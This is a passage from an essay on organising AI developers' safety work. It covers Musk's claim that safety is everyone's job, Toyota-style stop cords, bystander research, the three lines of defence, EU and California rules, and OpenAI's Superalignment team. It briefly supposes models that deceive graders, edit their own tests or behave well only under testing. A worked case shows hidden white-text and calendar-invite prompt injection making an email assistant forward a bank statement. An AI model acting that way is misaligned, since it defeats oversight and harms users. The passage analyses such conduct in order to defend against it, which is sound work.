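In February 2026, Elon Musk took the idea much further than Ball or Dekker. After former employees of his AI company, xAI, told reporters that its safety team was gone, Musk replied to a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on X that "everyone's job is safety". He dismissed safety departments as powerless fakes that exist to calm outsiders, and added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team and make the safest car and the safest rocket. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

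Mowshowitz answers that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team, and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. If so, the companies Musk cites combine shared responsibility with specialists. Mowshowitz agrees that safety should be everyone's job, but says the same of security, recruiting, quality and cost control, and companies still have dedicated staff for those.

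Musk does have one practice that could help information travel without a safety department. In technical reviews, he hears from the people who work under his direct subordinates and does not let them prepare, so that they can't make bad news sound better. An engineer worried about a model could tell him so directly. Musk would then decide whether to act, and in the same week, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), he was telling employees that what matters is "velocity and acceleration". The psychologist James Reason wrote in *Achieving a safe culture* that an ideal safety culture would keep working whatever the leader's personality or the company's commercial concerns. This will be hard for a company whose only safeguard is its employees' concern for safety, because the leader has so much influence over their priorities.

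By July, Musk wanted leading AI companies to review one another's models before release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. His proposal is hard to reconcile with the view that only the people building a model need to check it.

### A cord that anyone can pull

Factories have a much better version of shared responsibility, in which any worker can stop the work. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a loose bolt pulls a cord or presses a button. A light shows where the problem is, and a team leader walks over while the line keeps moving. If they fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the station, the leader cancels the call. Otherwise, that section of the line stops.

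Pulling the cord is easy, which is a large part of why it works. Most pulls bring help without stopping production. The worker doesn't have to prove that there is a fault or persuade a manager, and the team leader's job includes coming over to help. The worker does the same task many times a day, so she knows what a good result looks like. Afterwards the team looks for the cause so that the fault doesn't recur. The system depends on managers treating a pull as useful information, because nobody would pull the cord if managers shouted at those who did.

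Oil, construction and chemical companies often have a similar rule called stop-work authority. Any employee or contractor, however junior, may halt a job that looks dangerous. They tell the supervisor, someone deals with the hazard, and the job restarts once the people involved agree that it is safe. Employers usually promise not to punish anyone who stops a job in good faith, even if they were wrong about the danger.

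Using this authority takes more courage than pulling Toyota's cord, because the job stops at once and a supervisor with a schedule may be present. Contractors also want to be hired again, which makes it harder for them to stop a job. Aviation and healthcare have tried to help junior staff speak up by training them in crew resource management, which Dekker and Nyce (2014) describe as an attempt to move decision power downward. They also explore the idea that power runs through everything an organization does and is not something managers can hand over. On that view, a new right to stop work may change little if everyone still looks to the supervisor before speaking.

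### What an AI developer would need

OpenAI's automated monitor already works a little like Toyota's cord, because its alarms can lead people to pause a training run. But software raises these alarms, and only for certain kinds of breach. A full equivalent would let any engineer with access to a training run raise one too.

Larkfield might be able to afford letting employees pause training. Suppose it trains Heron on 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, or $100,000 an hour in total. If employees paused the run 200 times in a year, for half an hour each time, Larkfield would lose 100 hours and $10 million, a little over 1% of the year's computing bill. It would lose little of the training already done, because it saves checkpoints. But a six-week launch delay may cost far more, and hardly any company would let one junior engineer impose it alone. The cord therefore suits training and internal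 use better than the final decision to release.

Engineers would also need to know what counts as a fault. A loose bolt is obvious, but a strange result in training might be a bug, a harmless quirk or the first sign that a model is deceiving its graders. Larkfield could list some triggers in advance, such as a model editing its own tests, unexplained network traffic, or someone switching off a monitor. At OpenAI, a rule that unexplained traffic pauses the run might have started the investigation of the 2026 break-ins weeks earlier, though someone would still have had to recognize what the traffic meant.

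Someone has to be available at any hour to answer the call and know enough to judge it. The developer also needs someone to decide when to restart, and if that is the manager whose deadline is slipping, the pause may not last long.

An engineer who pulls the cord to stop a run also needs protection. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a former xAI engineer sued in 2026, claiming that the company fired him for raising safety concerns. Whether or not he is right, an engineer who could lose her job and her shares will think hard before stopping a run. A promise of protection from her own manager is unlikely to reassure her, so someone with power over that manager has to make it. A cord that anyone can pull therefore needs a central body to define when it should be pulled, staff the response and protect the people who use it.

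### Will anyone act if everyone is responsible?

Shared responsibility has a weakness that psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In 1968, Darley and Latané tested it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One was of a student who said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help until his microphone cut out after about two minutes. Some of the real students thought only they could hear him. Others thought one or four more people were listening, whom they couldn't talk to. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and get help.

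| Other people listening | Students who reported before the microphone cut out | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one listener would report by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column gives the chance that at least one listener reports, which is what matters to the victim. If n people are listening and each reports with probability P, independently of the others, that chance is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With five listeners and a P of 31%, it is about 84%. Each person was much less likely to help in a larger group, but the extra people eventually made up for it. By the same method, Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a single listener would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

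The students who stayed in their rooms were not indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help.

One variation of the experiment bears on Ball's worry that a safety team makes everyone else feel less responsible. Five students believed that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. All five went for help, though they could have left the matter to him. Five people are far too few to settle the question, but the result doesn't support the idea that having a specialist nearby makes others passive.

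Later research confirmed the basic effect and found its limits. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. It was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which people recognize faster, and when the bystanders were not strangers. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent toward a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those with company. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

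Evidence from real street conflicts is more encouraging still. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In 91% of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim. There were 16 bystanders on average, and each additional one raised the odds of someone helping by about 10%.

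### From bystanders to employees

Colleagues at an AI developer know one another, unlike strangers on a street, which should make them more willing to act. They can also ask whether anyone has reported a problem, which the students on the intercom could not do. But a training run that is going wrong shows up as an odd line in a log, so it is closer to the ambiguous cases in which people wait for someone else than to a visible fight. An employee who speaks up also takes social and financial risks, and Fischer and colleagues found that the bystander effect was stronger when the risks of helping were not physical.

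People who are neither confused nor afraid may also stay silent, because each would prefer that somebody else report the problem. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each engineer at Larkfield gains 10 if a fault in Heron is reported, and loses 2 in time and annoyance if she reports it herself. An engineer who is the only one to notice the fault will report it. If several notice and cannot coordinate, then in the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each reports just often enough that the others do equally well by reporting or waiting. With five engineers, each reports 33% of the time, and there is a 13% chance that nobody does. With twenty, each reports 8% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 18%.

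Toyota's cord makes reporting easier. If Larkfield did the same and lowered the burden of reporting from 2 to 0.2, the chance that all twenty people stay silent would fall below 2%. Naming one person to report would also work, since the others would know that it was up to her. The model probably overstates the risk of silence in obvious emergencies, given that larger crowds helped more often in the security-camera footage. It seems more believable for a questionable log entry that twenty people have seen, each assuming that someone else is investigating.

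None of this research covers the larger part of safety work, which is building tools such as monitors. Reporting a seizure takes a minute and reporting a strange log entry perhaps an hour, but the monitor that Larkfield needs before it can sell Heron to everyone takes a team weeks to build. People who would gladly report a problem will not do that work in their spare time. A company can rely on all its staff to notice problems if it makes reporting easy, but it has to assign and pay particular people to build the tools.

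### The problem of many hands

Diffusion of responsibility affects whether anyone acts before an accident. A related difficulty is deciding afterwards who was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. He argued that so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

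Suppose Heron learns to hide its mistakes and a customer is harmed as a result. One engineer wrote a hasty grader. Another noticed strange results and mentioned them in a chat channel. Their manager moved the deadline forward by a week. An evaluator ran the standard tests, which Heron passed, and the chief executive approved a release that looked like the previous five. Each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others.

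Thompson wanted to ask what each individual contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what others did and what the leader could have known. He also rejected blaming the organization as a whole, since this lets each person in it escape responsibility. In later work he added that people should answer for how they design an organization, as well as for the decisions made inside it.

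For Larkfield, this means that it needs more than a rule that "everyone is responsible". Before anything goes wrong, the company would have to write down who answers for each grader, who follows up on a strange result and who may move a deadline. The engineer who wrote the hasty grader would then answer for it, as would the manager who cut a week from her schedule and whoever decided that nobody needed to check.

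## The combined model: central rules and stopping powers, with safety work in every team

Larkfield could write down who is responsible for each grader and still have nobody checking that those people do what they promised. In the combined model, those people still do the everyday safety work, but a central group checks it, and auditors check both them and the central group.

Banks divide risk work in a similar way and call it the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who take the risk, such as traders. The second line helps them manage it, monitors them and challenges their decisions. The third line is an internal audit team, independent of management, that reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) dates the model to the late 1990s or early 2000s. It spread quickly after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads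 of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organization used it.

The standard version gives the second line no veto. A risk officer can object to a trade, but the managers who run the business still decide. An AI developer that wants the combined model therefore has to add stopping power to the three lines.

### The lines inside an AI developer

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, worked out who would belong to each line at an AI company. The first line runs from the leads of individual research projects or products up to the executive in charge of research or product development. They look for risks, estimate how likely and serious they are, and reduce them, for example by retraining the model on selected data or limiting who can use it. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility between executives, because each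 may then feel less responsible.

A safety engineer who works in the Heron team and whose promotion depends on Heron's manager belongs to the first line, whatever her job title.

Schuett puts the risk management team and the legal and compliance team in the second line, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. These teams write policies, train staff, explain the law, and check whether the first line's measures work. He would generally not include technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, so a company with many alignment researchers could still lack a second line.

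That advice is harder to follow than it looks. Schuett reports a common criticism of the three lines at banks, which is that second-line staff often lack the skills to challenge the people they monitor. At an AI developer, most of the people who can tell whether a model can break into a network work in technical safety teams. Larkfield's central group would probably need its own evaluators, who are told clearly that their job is now to check other teams.

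The third line tells the board how far to trust what the other two report. Directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer reports how much risk the company is taking, while the head of audit might report that the method for estimating it is flawed. Auditors could look for dangerous abilities that nobody tested for. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company follows its safety policy. Pausing a model is so expensive, Schuett argues, that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough.

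He also suggests that worried employees could take their concerns to the auditors, who don't answer to management but can see confidential material. An engineer whose research lead threatens to fire her for raising a warning would then have a route to the board.

Schuett acknowledges that audits annoy people and can delay releases, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence the auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. He also leaves open how a developer would run such a team from day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses some of the practical questions, including how much technical information auditors need, how to keep secrets safe without giving up independence, and how often to audit. Audit frequency matters a great deal at a company that releases several models a year, because an annual audit would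 usually come after the decisions it examined.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk, only studies of internal audit. In one of them, a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Their perception may be right, but it is much weaker evidence than a count of accidents. Schuett suspects that the research is missing partly because no one can run a randomized trial on how companies organize themselves, and partly because every company sets up the lines differently.

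### A problem two days before launch

Larkfield plans a Thursday launch for an assistant, built on Heron, that reads and replies to customers' email. On Tuesday morning, an engineer in the product team sends a test account a message with instructions hidden in white text. In 6 of 50 attempts, the assistant follows the instructions and forwards a bank statement to a stranger.

The product manager is responsible for the problem and can't hand it to the central safety group while she carries on preparing the launch. She stops the rollout, tells the group the same morning, and asks her team for options. They could delay the launch, remove the assistant's ability to send email, or build a filter that catches hidden instructions. By Wednesday noon they have a filter, the trick fails in 50 out of 50 attempts, and she wants to launch on time.

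Months earlier, the central group wrote a rule that no assistant may launch with the power to send email if a known type of attack succeeds more than 1% of the time. The group now has to judge whether the product team's evidence meets the rule. It doesn't, because an attack that works 6% of the time would still fail 50 times in a row in about one of every 20 such tests. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, Larkfield needs to see the attack fail about 300 times in a row.

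The group's evaluators run 300 attempts that afternoon, and all of them fail. They also try variations, as a real attacker would. When they hide the instructions in a calendar invitation, the attack works 21 times out of 300, or 7%. The group blocks the sending feature but lets the launch go ahead on Thursday with an assistant that only drafts replies, which customers read before sending.

The product manager and the head of product made most of the decisions here, including whether to build a filter and whether a smaller launch was worthwhile. The central group decided only whether the product met the rule. If the chief executive thinks the group is wrong, she can appeal to the board's risk committee, but she can't lift the block herself. Under the standard three lines model, the group would have presented the same 7% to the head of product, who could have launched anyway, and the board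 might have heard about it a month later.

Larkfield's auditors take no part in the decision, so that they can judge it impartially later. Over the following weeks they investigate why no one found a well-known type of attack until two days before launch. They discover that the product team's test plan left it out, and that the central group approved the plan in the spring without reading it closely. They report both failures to the board. A company with only the first two lines would probably have treated the discovery as a success and not asked why it came so late.

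The rule helped a lot on Wednesday because it meant nobody had to decide, with a day left, how much risk was acceptable.

### What experts wanted in 2023

In April and May 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks) should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of the 51 who replied, about half of whom worked at such companies. Respondents rated 50 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but some statements were optional, so fewer people rated those.

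| AGI companies should... | Agreed | Didn't know | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 98.0% | 0% | 51 |
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 0% | 51 |
| have an internal audit team that reports to the board | 86.3% | 0% | 51 |
| have a risk committee on the board | 81.1% | 10.8% | 37 |
| have a chief risk officer | 78.9% | 10.5% | 38 |
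| adopt a company-wide risk management framework | 56.9% | 25.5% | 51 |

Support for the parts of the three lines was high, though slightly lower than support for model testing. People at AGI companies supported internal audit less than academics did (an average of 1.12 against 1.73 on a scale from −2 to 2), and they also supported pausing dangerous training less. The groups were too small for either difference to be statistically significant.

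These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves, mostly people who already worked on AI safety and governance, and suspect that the statements' abstract wording raised agreement. Respondents agreed with nearly everything, and on average only 4.6% disagreed with a given statement. None of the statements covered who should have the final say. Someone who thinks a company should pause dangerous training could want the safety group, the chief executive or the board to order the pause. One respondent did propose controls to stop any single person or group from deploying a system that the company's own checks had found potentially harmful, which is close to the combined model. Another proposed the three lines by name.

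The field has changed since the survey. At the time, Schuett and colleagues could find no public evidence that AGI companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. By 2025, European officials were asking for all three or something similar.

### What the European code asks for

The division of responsibility in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) matches the three lines. The executives who own the risk are the first line, the separate risk officer is the second, and the audit function is the third, with a board committee above them. These executives also manage the response to serious incidents and delegate smaller responsibilities to the managers of particular products or research areas.

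Companies have some freedom in how they do this. The code describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient, and small companies may use a simpler one. The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce those duties from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls.

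The code also covers a "healthy risk culture", in which the people who manage risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach". Under the code, leaders should explain the safety policy to staff and let them challenge decisions. Incentives should discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risk should be independent enough to be unbiased. Anonymous surveys should find that employees feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. The company should remind employees of its whistleblower policy every year, and it must not retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities.

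An anonymous survey is an easy way to test whether safety is really part of everyone's job. If 80% of Larkfield's central group but only 30% of its product engineers say they would report a problem, that would suggest many product engineers don't treat safety as part of their job, which the company couldn't learn from an organization chart.

The code does not require a central safety team. It comes close to requiring a named officer, since its suggested arrangement includes the separate risk executive. The duty to stop falls on the company, which must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model unless it has judged the risks acceptable. The company chooses who makes that judgment, so the executive who wants to launch might also be the one who makes it.

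Developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by an imaginary developer and based mainly on the code. It has a section on defining responsibilities, providing resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

### What California asks for

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for ensuring that it carries out the rest of the framework, and how it reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model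 or using it extensively internally.

The law does not require a safety team, a risk officer or anybody with the power to stop a launch. A developer could probably satisfy the governance duty by writing that its chief executive decides everything after reading a report. But developers have to follow the frameworks they publish, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. If Larkfield promised in its framework that the central group could block a launch, ignoring a block would break the law. The company could still change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because a promised stopping power is legally binding, cautious lawyers have a reason to advise companies against promising one.

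SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report dangers for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer must give the person who reports a danger monthly updates, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. These rules clearly cover an evaluator, but they may not cover the product engineer who found the hidden-text attack. A company that wrote safety duties into every engineer's job would arguably extend the protection to many more people.

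Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles, including safety, accountability and governance, and finds only partial or vague agreement. It questions whether rules based on disclosure are enough for catastrophic risks. Disclosure does at least let outsiders see what a company has promised about who can stop a project.

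### When each line relies on the others

The main criticism of the three lines is that staff in each may put in less effort because they expect the other two to catch what they miss. Suppose each line at Larkfield independently catches 80% of serious problems. All three would miss a problem only 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. If less effort lowers each line's catch rate to 40%, all three would miss a problem 0.6³ of the time, or 21.6%, which is slightly worse than the 20% that one careful line would miss.

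The lines may also fail together if the central group and the auditors read only the product team's report. Schuett cites this as a known weakness at banks, where the second line may not realize it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

After the financial crisis and the Libor scandal, in which bankers manipulated a key interest rate, the UK Parliament appointed the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concludes that the "three lines of defence" model, which many banks had adopted with regulators' encouragement, appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that banks had blurred responsibilities and diluted accountability, that risk, compliance and audit officers lacked the status to challenge front-line staff, and that much of the system had become box-ticking.

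Senior bankers said that they hadn't known what was going on. When they couldn't claim ignorance, they said that everyone had taken part in the decision, which the Commission compared to the plot of *Murder on the Orient Express*. This is the problem of many hands again, but here some of the people involved had an interest in keeping it unclear who was responsible.

The Commission based its verdict on testimony and documents, and did not compare banks that used the three lines with similar banks that didn't. It also blamed pay, poor regulation and the expectation that taxpayers would rescue failing banks. A trader with a huge bonus at stake might have defeated any system of oversight. So the verdict is good evidence that three lines can exist on paper while achieving little, but weaker evidence that the banks would have done better without them.

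The Commission's remedies were mostly about people. It wanted banks to assign each key responsibility to one senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or sharing the decision. If the bank failed in that area, this person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Britain introduced a version of this in 2016 but dropped the reversed burden of proof. The Commission also wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and more protection for their independence. It wanted banks to hold back much more of senior staff's pay, in many cases for up to ten years.

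Larkfield could copy most of this without a new law. It could name the head of product as the owner of the email assistant's risks, and withhold some of her shares for several years in case the assistant turns out to have harmed people. She would then lose money if the launch went badly, which would give her a reason to find the calendar attack before the safety group does.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main international body, revised the model in 2020 and dropped "of Defense" from its name. The lines are now roles rather than departments, and people in all three work at the same time. Management is still responsible for managing risk, even when specialists help. Jayant Kumar Dash, a former executive director of the Reserve Bank of India, emphasized this in a speech to compliance and risk officers, saying that the first line owns the risk and takes ultimate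 responsibility for policies, processes and controls (Dash, 2025).

This answers the complaint about blurred responsibility fairly well, since Larkfield's product manager could not defend herself by saying that email attacks were the safety group's business. It answers the complaint about status much less well, because redrawing the diagram doesn't give a risk officer any more standing with traders. The revision also lets companies blend first-line and second-line roles. Jenitha John, who led the task force, said in the IIA's *Important update Three Lines Model* that organizations must work out structures that suit them. An AI developer might take this as permission to put its head of research in charge of checking research. The European code is stricter, since its suggested arrangement keeps the executive who monitors risk out of research and product development.

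Banks have also had difficulty putting risk staff inside every business unit. According to *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, embedding risk controllers in the first line was costly and left it top-heavy. Many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, revised their frameworks, and some banks added intermediate lines.

An AI developer would run into the same difficulty. If Larkfield put two safety engineers in each of its twenty teams, it would need forty people with scarce skills and would have to decide who sets their pay. If the product managers do, the engineers have a reason to keep quiet about a problem two days before a launch. If the central group does, they can speak more freely, but their colleagues may treat them as inspectors and stop showing them unfinished work. Larkfield could let the product managers direct the engineers' daily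 work and give the central group the final decision on pay and promotion. That would protect an engineer who reports a problem, but she would still have to earn her teammates' trust.

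## A single alignment team whose leader expects the company to answer to it

The head of an alignment team could lose his colleagues' trust by acting as though they all worked for him. Ball thought this might have happened with OpenAI's Superalignment team. The team lasted less than eleven months, but journalists, former employees and court witnesses have described enough of its history to show which parts of Ball's suspicion the evidence supports.

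### What OpenAI set up in July 2023

OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Human raters can't reliably judge a model that knows far more than they do, so the team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and run it on vast amounts of computing power. Researchers would use some models to help people check other models' work, and would search automatically for bad behavior and for its causes inside the neural network. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether their tests could detect them.

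Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. Leike was already head of alignment, and most of his old team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). OpenAI also promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the four years, which Leike described at the time as "not a small amount".

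When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it did not mention approving launches or reviewing other teams' work. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, while people elsewhere in the company kept working on the safety of ChatGPT and other current models. Sutskever may have had authority over other researchers as chief scientist, but nothing in the announcement gave him or Leike authority over the rest of the company as leaders of Superalignment.

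### The missing chips

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. The team got a much smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. When its researchers asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held up its more ambitious ideas.

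Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Sources who wanted more chips are also not neutral about whether they had enough. Still, they all agreed on the main point, and *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a timeline of the departures, quotes a TechCrunch report in which someone on the team made the same complaint.

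One source told Kahn that the team never learned how the company would count the 20%. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team might have expected 20,000 of them for all four years. If the promise meant 5% a year, the team would get 5,000 a year. OpenAI could even have supplied 1,000 chips in each of the first three years and 17,000 in the fourth, in which case it had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. Few readers of the announcement would have understood it that way, and a research leader can't plan much around a promise that lets the company hold back most of the chips until 2026.

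### Sutskever's vote against Altman

In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Sam Altman. Of the events around Superalignment, this vote looks most like an alignment leader trying to make the company answer to him, so his reasons for it matter.

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever explained under oath why he had thought the board should fire Altman. At the independent directors' request, he had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, since before Superalignment existed, so the team's struggle for chips can't have been his original reason. Helen Toner, another director, gave similar reasons at a trial in 2026, and Fortune (2026) quotes her on Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to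 board oversight.

Sutskever also testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on a safety review. In the deposition, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through that review. He had relied on what Murati told him and had not asked the colleague. A safety leader with the power to remove people ought to check such claims more carefully than one who can only advise.

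Sutskever could vote to fire the chief executive because he was a director. Leike, who led the same team, was not on the board and had no such power.

More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Sutskever, who had not expected them to feel strongly either way, signed it too, and later said he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman came back and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever never returned to work, and Kahn's sources said he played no further part in directing the team. Most of the sources thought chips became harder to get after he stopped working, because the team had lost the only member with enough political capital to argue for them. One disagreed and said the problems went back to the beginning. Both accounts could be true if executives had been reluctant to give the team chips from the start and found it easier to refuse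 once Sutskever was gone.

### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever formally left in May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". In his deposition he said he left because he had a big new vision that suited a new company better.

Leike resigned in the same week and was much more critical. He wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, until they reached a breaking point. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

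OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was closing the team and reassigning them. According to Axios, the company said the integration had begun "weeks ago", so it may have decided this before either leader resigned.

Altman first responded that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The next day, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer response, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces. They pointed to the company's safety work on GPT-4 and to its Preparedness Framework. They wrote that more capable models would need a great deal of new work, including on scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check), which had been one of Superalignment's subjects. They accepted that meeting their safety standard might delay releases. They also wanted a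 "very tight feedback loop" and harmony between safety and capabilities, and promised to keep doing safety research on different timescales.

This answered Leike's complaint about priorities, at least in words. But they didn't mention the 20% or explain who would now do the long-term research and what would protect its share of the chips.

### What Leike asked for

Ball wrote his Hyperdimensional essay within days of the thread. He quotes Leike's statement that OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company", calls it a command, and invites readers to imagine what Leike was like when he had power there. Ball observes that many people in AI think alignment is the hardest problem humanity has ever faced. He finds it easy to see how the leader of the team working on it "might become officious" and believe the whole organization should be accountable to him.

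Ball was right to write "might", because his only evidence is the tone of one sentence that Leike wrote after resigning. He has no example of Leike giving orders to another team, holding up a launch, or demanding that a colleague report to him. Colleagues who found Leike overbearing may have had little reason to tell a reporter, so Ball could be right about his manner. But in the documented events, executives turned down the team's requests and then closed the team, so the company didn't answer to Leike even if he expected it to.

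His own statements were mostly about resources and standards. He wanted more computing power for his team. He also wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its "bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models, and listed security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness, alignment, confidentiality and societal impact. Only alignment, and perhaps robustness, was clearly Superalignment's own work. People he didn't manage would have done most of the extra work, which suggests he wasn't trying to increase his own power.

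"Safety-first" is a standard for the company to meet, but Leike did not explain who would judge whether OpenAI had met it. Ball's suspicion is most plausible here, because a leader who demands a standard without naming a judge may intend to be the judge himself. But Leike was leaving, and he ended by telling OpenAI's employees that they could make the cultural change themselves and that he was counting on them. Ball also thinks everyone in the organization should attend to safety, so he and Leike are closer on this point than his essay suggests.

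### Claiming authority because the work is important

Even if Ball was wrong about Leike, another company could end up with the leader he described. Suppose Larkfield's head of alignment believes, perhaps correctly, that her team is working on the most important problem in the world, and she starts telling other teams how to set up their training runs. Some managers comply because they assume the chief executive is behind her, and others ignore her. Nobody knows which of her requests are orders. When a request turns out badly, the managers who complied blame her, and she says she was only giving advice.

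She wrongly thinks that important work comes with authority over other people's work. Larkfield's electricians, for example, don't choose what the company trains, even though a training run stops immediately if the electricity fails.

In her defense, she may be the first to learn something that the whole company has to act on. If her researchers discover that Heron behaves well only when it detects a test, she should report it even though launches aren't her job. And when a company announces that a problem could end in human extinction, as OpenAI did when it launched Superalignment, the person asked to solve it can reasonably expect executives to listen. Larkfield could avoid most of the confusion by writing down what she may decide, who must respond when she brings an urgent finding, and how quickly.

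### Judging projects that compete for the same chips

Larkfield has 50,000 chips. The head of alignment has 2,000 of them and wants 6,000, while the team building Heron's successor needs 30,000. If she can veto the new training run, she can free those 30,000 chips, and some of them will probably go to her. She may honestly believe that the run is dangerous, but the head of research will never be sure that she does. The two could also agree that she will approve the run in exchange for her 4,000 extra chips. The company's safety decision would then depend on a negotiation over her budget.

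Alignment research can itself be risky. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to train misaligned models deliberately and to build a system that could do AI research by itself. Both plans needed a reviewer from outside the team, because a head of alignment who was also the company's final judge of safety would have been approving their own experiments.

But taking her out of the decision doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the executives who would decide instead also want the chips. McGrew and Murati had the rest of OpenAI's research and products to think about when they turned down Superalignment's requests. They may still have decided well, since someone has to divide the chips and every research team wants more, but they were no more neutral than Leike was. Larkfield could fix the alignment budget a year ahead, so that no verdict on a model changes it, and let the head of alignment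 give evidence to a decision-maker who has no use for the chips.

### Colleagues who stop sharing

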